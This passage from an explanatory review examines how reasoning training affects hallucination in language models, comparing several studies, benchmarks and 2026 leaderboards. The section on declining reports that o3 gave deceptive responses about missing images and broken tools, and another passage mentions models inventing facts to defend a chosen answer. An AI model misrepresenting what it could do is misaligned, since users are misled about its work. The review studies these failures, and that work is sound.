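| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
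| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Fine-tuning only | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models with both kinds of training improved on both tests, while every model with only one kind lost accuracy on at least one test.

Despite the paper's title, these figures measure accuracy, not hallucination. A model that learned to write "I don't know" more often would also become less accurate. Yao and colleagues count a response with no usable answer as a hallucination. When they asked DeepMath-Zero for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, it repeated an invented quotation until it reached its length limit. MiMo's 30-point drop on TriviaQA could therefore come largely from responses that never reached an answer.

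The groups also differ in size, developer and training data, and Yao and colleagues trained none of the models. The Qwen3-32B result comes from running one model with thinking on and off, so it shows the effect of using reasoning, not of training for it. Most of the other comparisons mix both effects. For example, DeepSeek-R1 differs from DeepSeek-V3 in its training and also writes a chain of thought before it answers. Three of the four gains on SimpleQA are at most 1 point, which is close to what chance could produce with 4,326 questions. The gains on TriviaQA, which has four times as many questions, are more convincing.

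Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek-R1. They compared six pairs of models on three other tests and found that the reasoning model hallucinated more in every pair. Four of the six reasoning models had only been fine-tuned on chains of thought written by R1, and this kind of training usually lowered accuracy in Yao and colleagues' study too. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and they conflict most clearly over R1 itself.

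The choice of questions may explain that conflict. SimpleQA and TriviaQA require a model to recall a fact. Li and Ng used TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions; HalluQA, which is similar; and a part of HaluEval in which the model only has to pick the correct one of two given answers. A long chain of thought can help a model recall a fact, but it can also make the model more likely to abandon a correct first answer. No one has tested this explanation by giving R1 and V3 both kinds of questions under the same conditions.

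### How training could cause the errors

Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. If a chain of thought contains a false statement but ends with the right answer, RL makes the whole chain more likely, including the false statement. They read 200 responses to HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to wrong steps in the reasoning. But they selected only questions on which R1 did worse, and a long chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer will usually contain a wrong step.

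Li and Ng also give a mathematical argument that training is unstable when the model rarely answers correctly. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. In the simplest form of RL, an attempt changes the weights only if it is rewarded. At p = 1%, on average, 99 attempts in 100 change nothing and the other one causes a large update. The ratio of the updates' standard deviation to their average size is √((1 − p) ÷ p), which is about 9.9 at p = 1% and 1 at p = 50%. Li and Ng add that the model has to keep trying unlikely answers to find a rewarded one, and that if it always gives the same wrong answer, it never gets a signal to change.

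The last point explains why RL may fail to remove a hallucination the model already has, but not why RL would create one. The argument also applies to any model rewarded this way, whether or not it writes a chain of thought. Li and Ng's remedy tests their idea more directly. It checks each sentence of the reasoning against a source such as Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the source supports it, −1 if the source contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The average score is added to the reward for the answer. A correct answer after ten sentences, six supported and two contradicted, would receive a reward of 1 + (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 1.4. The training also makes the contradicted sentences less likely, even when the answer is right. Li and Ng report that small Qwen and Llama models trained this way hallucinated less and did better at mathematics.

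Yao and colleagues describe two ways reasoning goes wrong. In the first, the model repeats the same mistaken idea in different words, as with the invented quotation. In the second, the answer doesn't match the reasoning. When asked who founded the jazz group the Red Hot Peppers, one model settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain of thought and then answered Fred Hager. On TriviaQA, DeepMath-Zero repeated a mistaken idea in 14.7% of its wrong answers and contradicted its own reasoning in 4.3%. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training, the figures were 5.8% and 1.0%.

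These two problems can't account for all of DeepMath-Zero's 20-point drop in accuracy. The model answered 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions wrongly, so the problems affected at most about 12% of all questions. Even if it would otherwise have answered all the affected questions correctly, about 8 points of the drop would remain unexplained.

Poorer calibration may be part of the problem. Yao and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times and used the share of answers matching the most common one as its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, which had only been fine-tuned. It fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. A badly calibrated model has less basis for deciding when to abstain, but these results don't show that miscalibration caused the errors. Yao and colleagues also claim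 that the models' internal activity contains less information about whether an answer will be right. Their evidence is weak, because nine of the ten scores for this test are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies.

Simple forgetting is a less likely explanation. DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA although its weights had changed very little. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed nearly 300 times as much on average, yet its accuracy rose. Although an average can hide small but important changes, this result suggests that training affected how DeepMath-Zero uses its knowledge more than it erased facts.

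### Losing and relearning the ability to decline

RL can also discourage a model from declining to answer if declining earns no credit. The change from o1 to o3 on PersonQA fits this explanation, but OpenAI hasn't published the rewards it used for either model.

OpenAI tried to reverse the problem in GPT-5 by giving gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or completely impossible, such as questions about a missing image or searches with a broken tool, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. It then compared the model with o3.

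| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses when the image is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| AbstentionBench, share of questions correctly declined | 44% | 53% |

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues) contains questions that a model should not answer directly because they are vague, badly posed or impossible to answer. Progress on it was much smaller than on the first two tests, which closely resemble the situations OpenAI used in training. The model seems to have learned to recognise those situations better than it learned a general habit of declining. OpenAI doesn't report AbstentionBench results for a non-reasoning model, so these results don't show whether training to reason lowered abstention.

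### Turning thinking on in the same model

Some models can answer with or without thinking, so researchers can measure how reasoning affects recall of a fixed set of stored facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B in *Thinking to Recall*. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills simple templates with names. Almost all the questions had one hop.

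The researchers asked each question up to 100 times and measured the chance that at least one of k answers was right. If thinking only made likely answers more likely, its advantage should shrink as k grows, because a model without thinking would also find those answers eventually. If thinking instead raised the chance of a right answer from 0.1% to 2%, it would make little difference on a single attempt, but it would raise the chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts from about 10% to 87%.

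Thinking helped all three models on both sets of questions at every number of attempts, and its advantage often grew with more attempts. In some cases, it nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one right answer. This agrees with WikiProfile, in which thinking recovered many stored facts that models had failed to recall. But a user who gets one answer benefits only from the single-attempt gain, which was smaller. More varied guessing can also produce a right answer among 100 attempts, although the researchers limited this on EntityQuestions by choosing types of question with many possible answers.

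Thinking doesn't seem to help by breaking questions into parts. It helped no more on questions labelled as requiring reasoning or several steps than on simple ones, though few questions had those labels and the estimates were imprecise.

Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The model did worse when the sentence appeared only once, so at least part of the gain came from the extra tokens rather than from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

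In one case, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. It answered 2019 when it didn't think first. When it did, it gave the right year, 2018, even though its chain of thought only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't carry out. The model also answered 2018 after long filler text, but not after a single "Let me think."

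With ordinary thinking, accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler provided roughly three-quarters or more of the gain on a single attempt. Filler did less well over many attempts, so Gekhman and colleagues looked for a second cause in the facts the model writes down before answering.

They extracted these facts from each chain of thought and removed any that repeated the question or stated its answer. They then gave the model the list and had it answer again, in one case with thinking off and in the other with the list in place of its chain of thought. In both cases, the model did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the chain of thought with the list worked as well as full thinking and used far fewer tokens.

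For instance, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but its chain of thought listed all ten kings. When the researchers gave it that chain of thought with the statement about the tenth king removed, it correctly answered Birendra. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

The lists probably help recall, but they may also reveal part of the answer. The researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. A list of kings in order also makes the next king easier to find than an unordered set of related facts would. The filler experiment doesn't have this problem because filler contains no information about any question.

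### When the recalled facts are false

The facts in a chain of thought can be hallucinations. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact in 100 chains of thought per question. They discarded chains that contained no facts or whose facts Gemini couldn't verify. They called a chain clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false.

| | Right answers after a clean chain | Right answers after a hallucinated chain |
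|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps are calculated across all questions, and a question about an obscure person makes both false facts and a wrong answer more likely. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared clean and hallucinated chains for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten chains of each kind and excluded those that the model always or never answered correctly. They then plotted the share of right answers after hallucinated chains against the share after clean ones. They reasoned that if the two shares did not differ, the points would follow a line with a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which they interpreted as evidence that false facts make a right answer less likely.

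A slope below 1 is weaker evidence that false facts have an effect than it seems. With few clean chains per question, the measured share of right answers is noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens an ordinary fitted line. If questions were spread evenly from very hard to very easy and false facts had no effect, the slope would still be about 0.83 with ten clean chains per question and about 0.96 with 50. The average difference between clean and hallucinated chains for the same question would have been a better measure.

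Another result in the paper suggests that this difference is small. Choosing only chains that mention facts raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and choosing only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.4% and then to 59.8%. Removing chains with false facts therefore added only 1.1 and 1.4 points. If about half of the chains contained a false fact, chains without one would be right only 2 to 3 points more often than the others for the same question. The difference could be larger if many questions had no chains free of false facts to choose from. Still, most of the 15-point and 39-point gaps in the table probably come from differences between questions.

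Even a reliable difference within each question would not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers. A model that confuses two people with similar names early in its reasoning may state false facts and also give the wrong answer. It may also choose an answer first and invent facts to support it, as GPT-4 did when it defended its claims about prime numbers. Longer chains have more chances to include a false fact, and a model may write longer chains when it is less certain.

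To test whether false facts in the reasoning cause wrong answers, researchers would have to edit individual facts in the chain of thought, as Sinha and colleagues edited the history of a running sum. Gekhman and colleagues altered the chains in their filler and fact-list experiments, but they only observed the false facts. The evidence that thinking helps recall is therefore stronger than the evidence that false facts cause wrong answers.

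### Which models and questions benefit in 2026

Reasoning models now differ so much that knowing a model is one tells us little about how often it hallucinates. On a leaderboard for AA-Omniscience from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which means it answered 37% of all questions wrongly. On a later leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, so it answered 24% wrongly. Both models ran at very high reasoning settings. The model with the lowest hallucination rate was Grok 4.20, a reasoning model, on the first leaderboard and MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning, on the second.

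More reasoning by the same model doesn't necessarily help either. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its "high" reasoning setting and 43 at the next setting up. Changes in right and wrong answers can cancel out in a net score, but the extra reasoning brought no overall benefit on these questions.

Thinking is most likely to help with a short question when the model has stored the answer but can't easily recall it. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, weaker models benefited more, and Qwen3-32B benefited most. If the model never stored the fact, the effect of thinking depends on whether the model has learned to decline to answer. In longer answers, more reasoning can increase the number of false or unsupported claims, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in HALLUHARD.

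Of these training choices, rewarding models for admitting failure has the clearest support, which comes from the tests with missing images and broken tools. Fine-tuning on long chains of thought before RL is associated with better recall than either stage alone, but the models compared also differ in other ways. Checking the facts in a model's reasoning during training is promising but less widely tested.

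OpenAI now measures hallucination on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that difference could come from how the conversations were selected, if they include ones in which users had caught Sol making a mistake. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning can't be its main cause.
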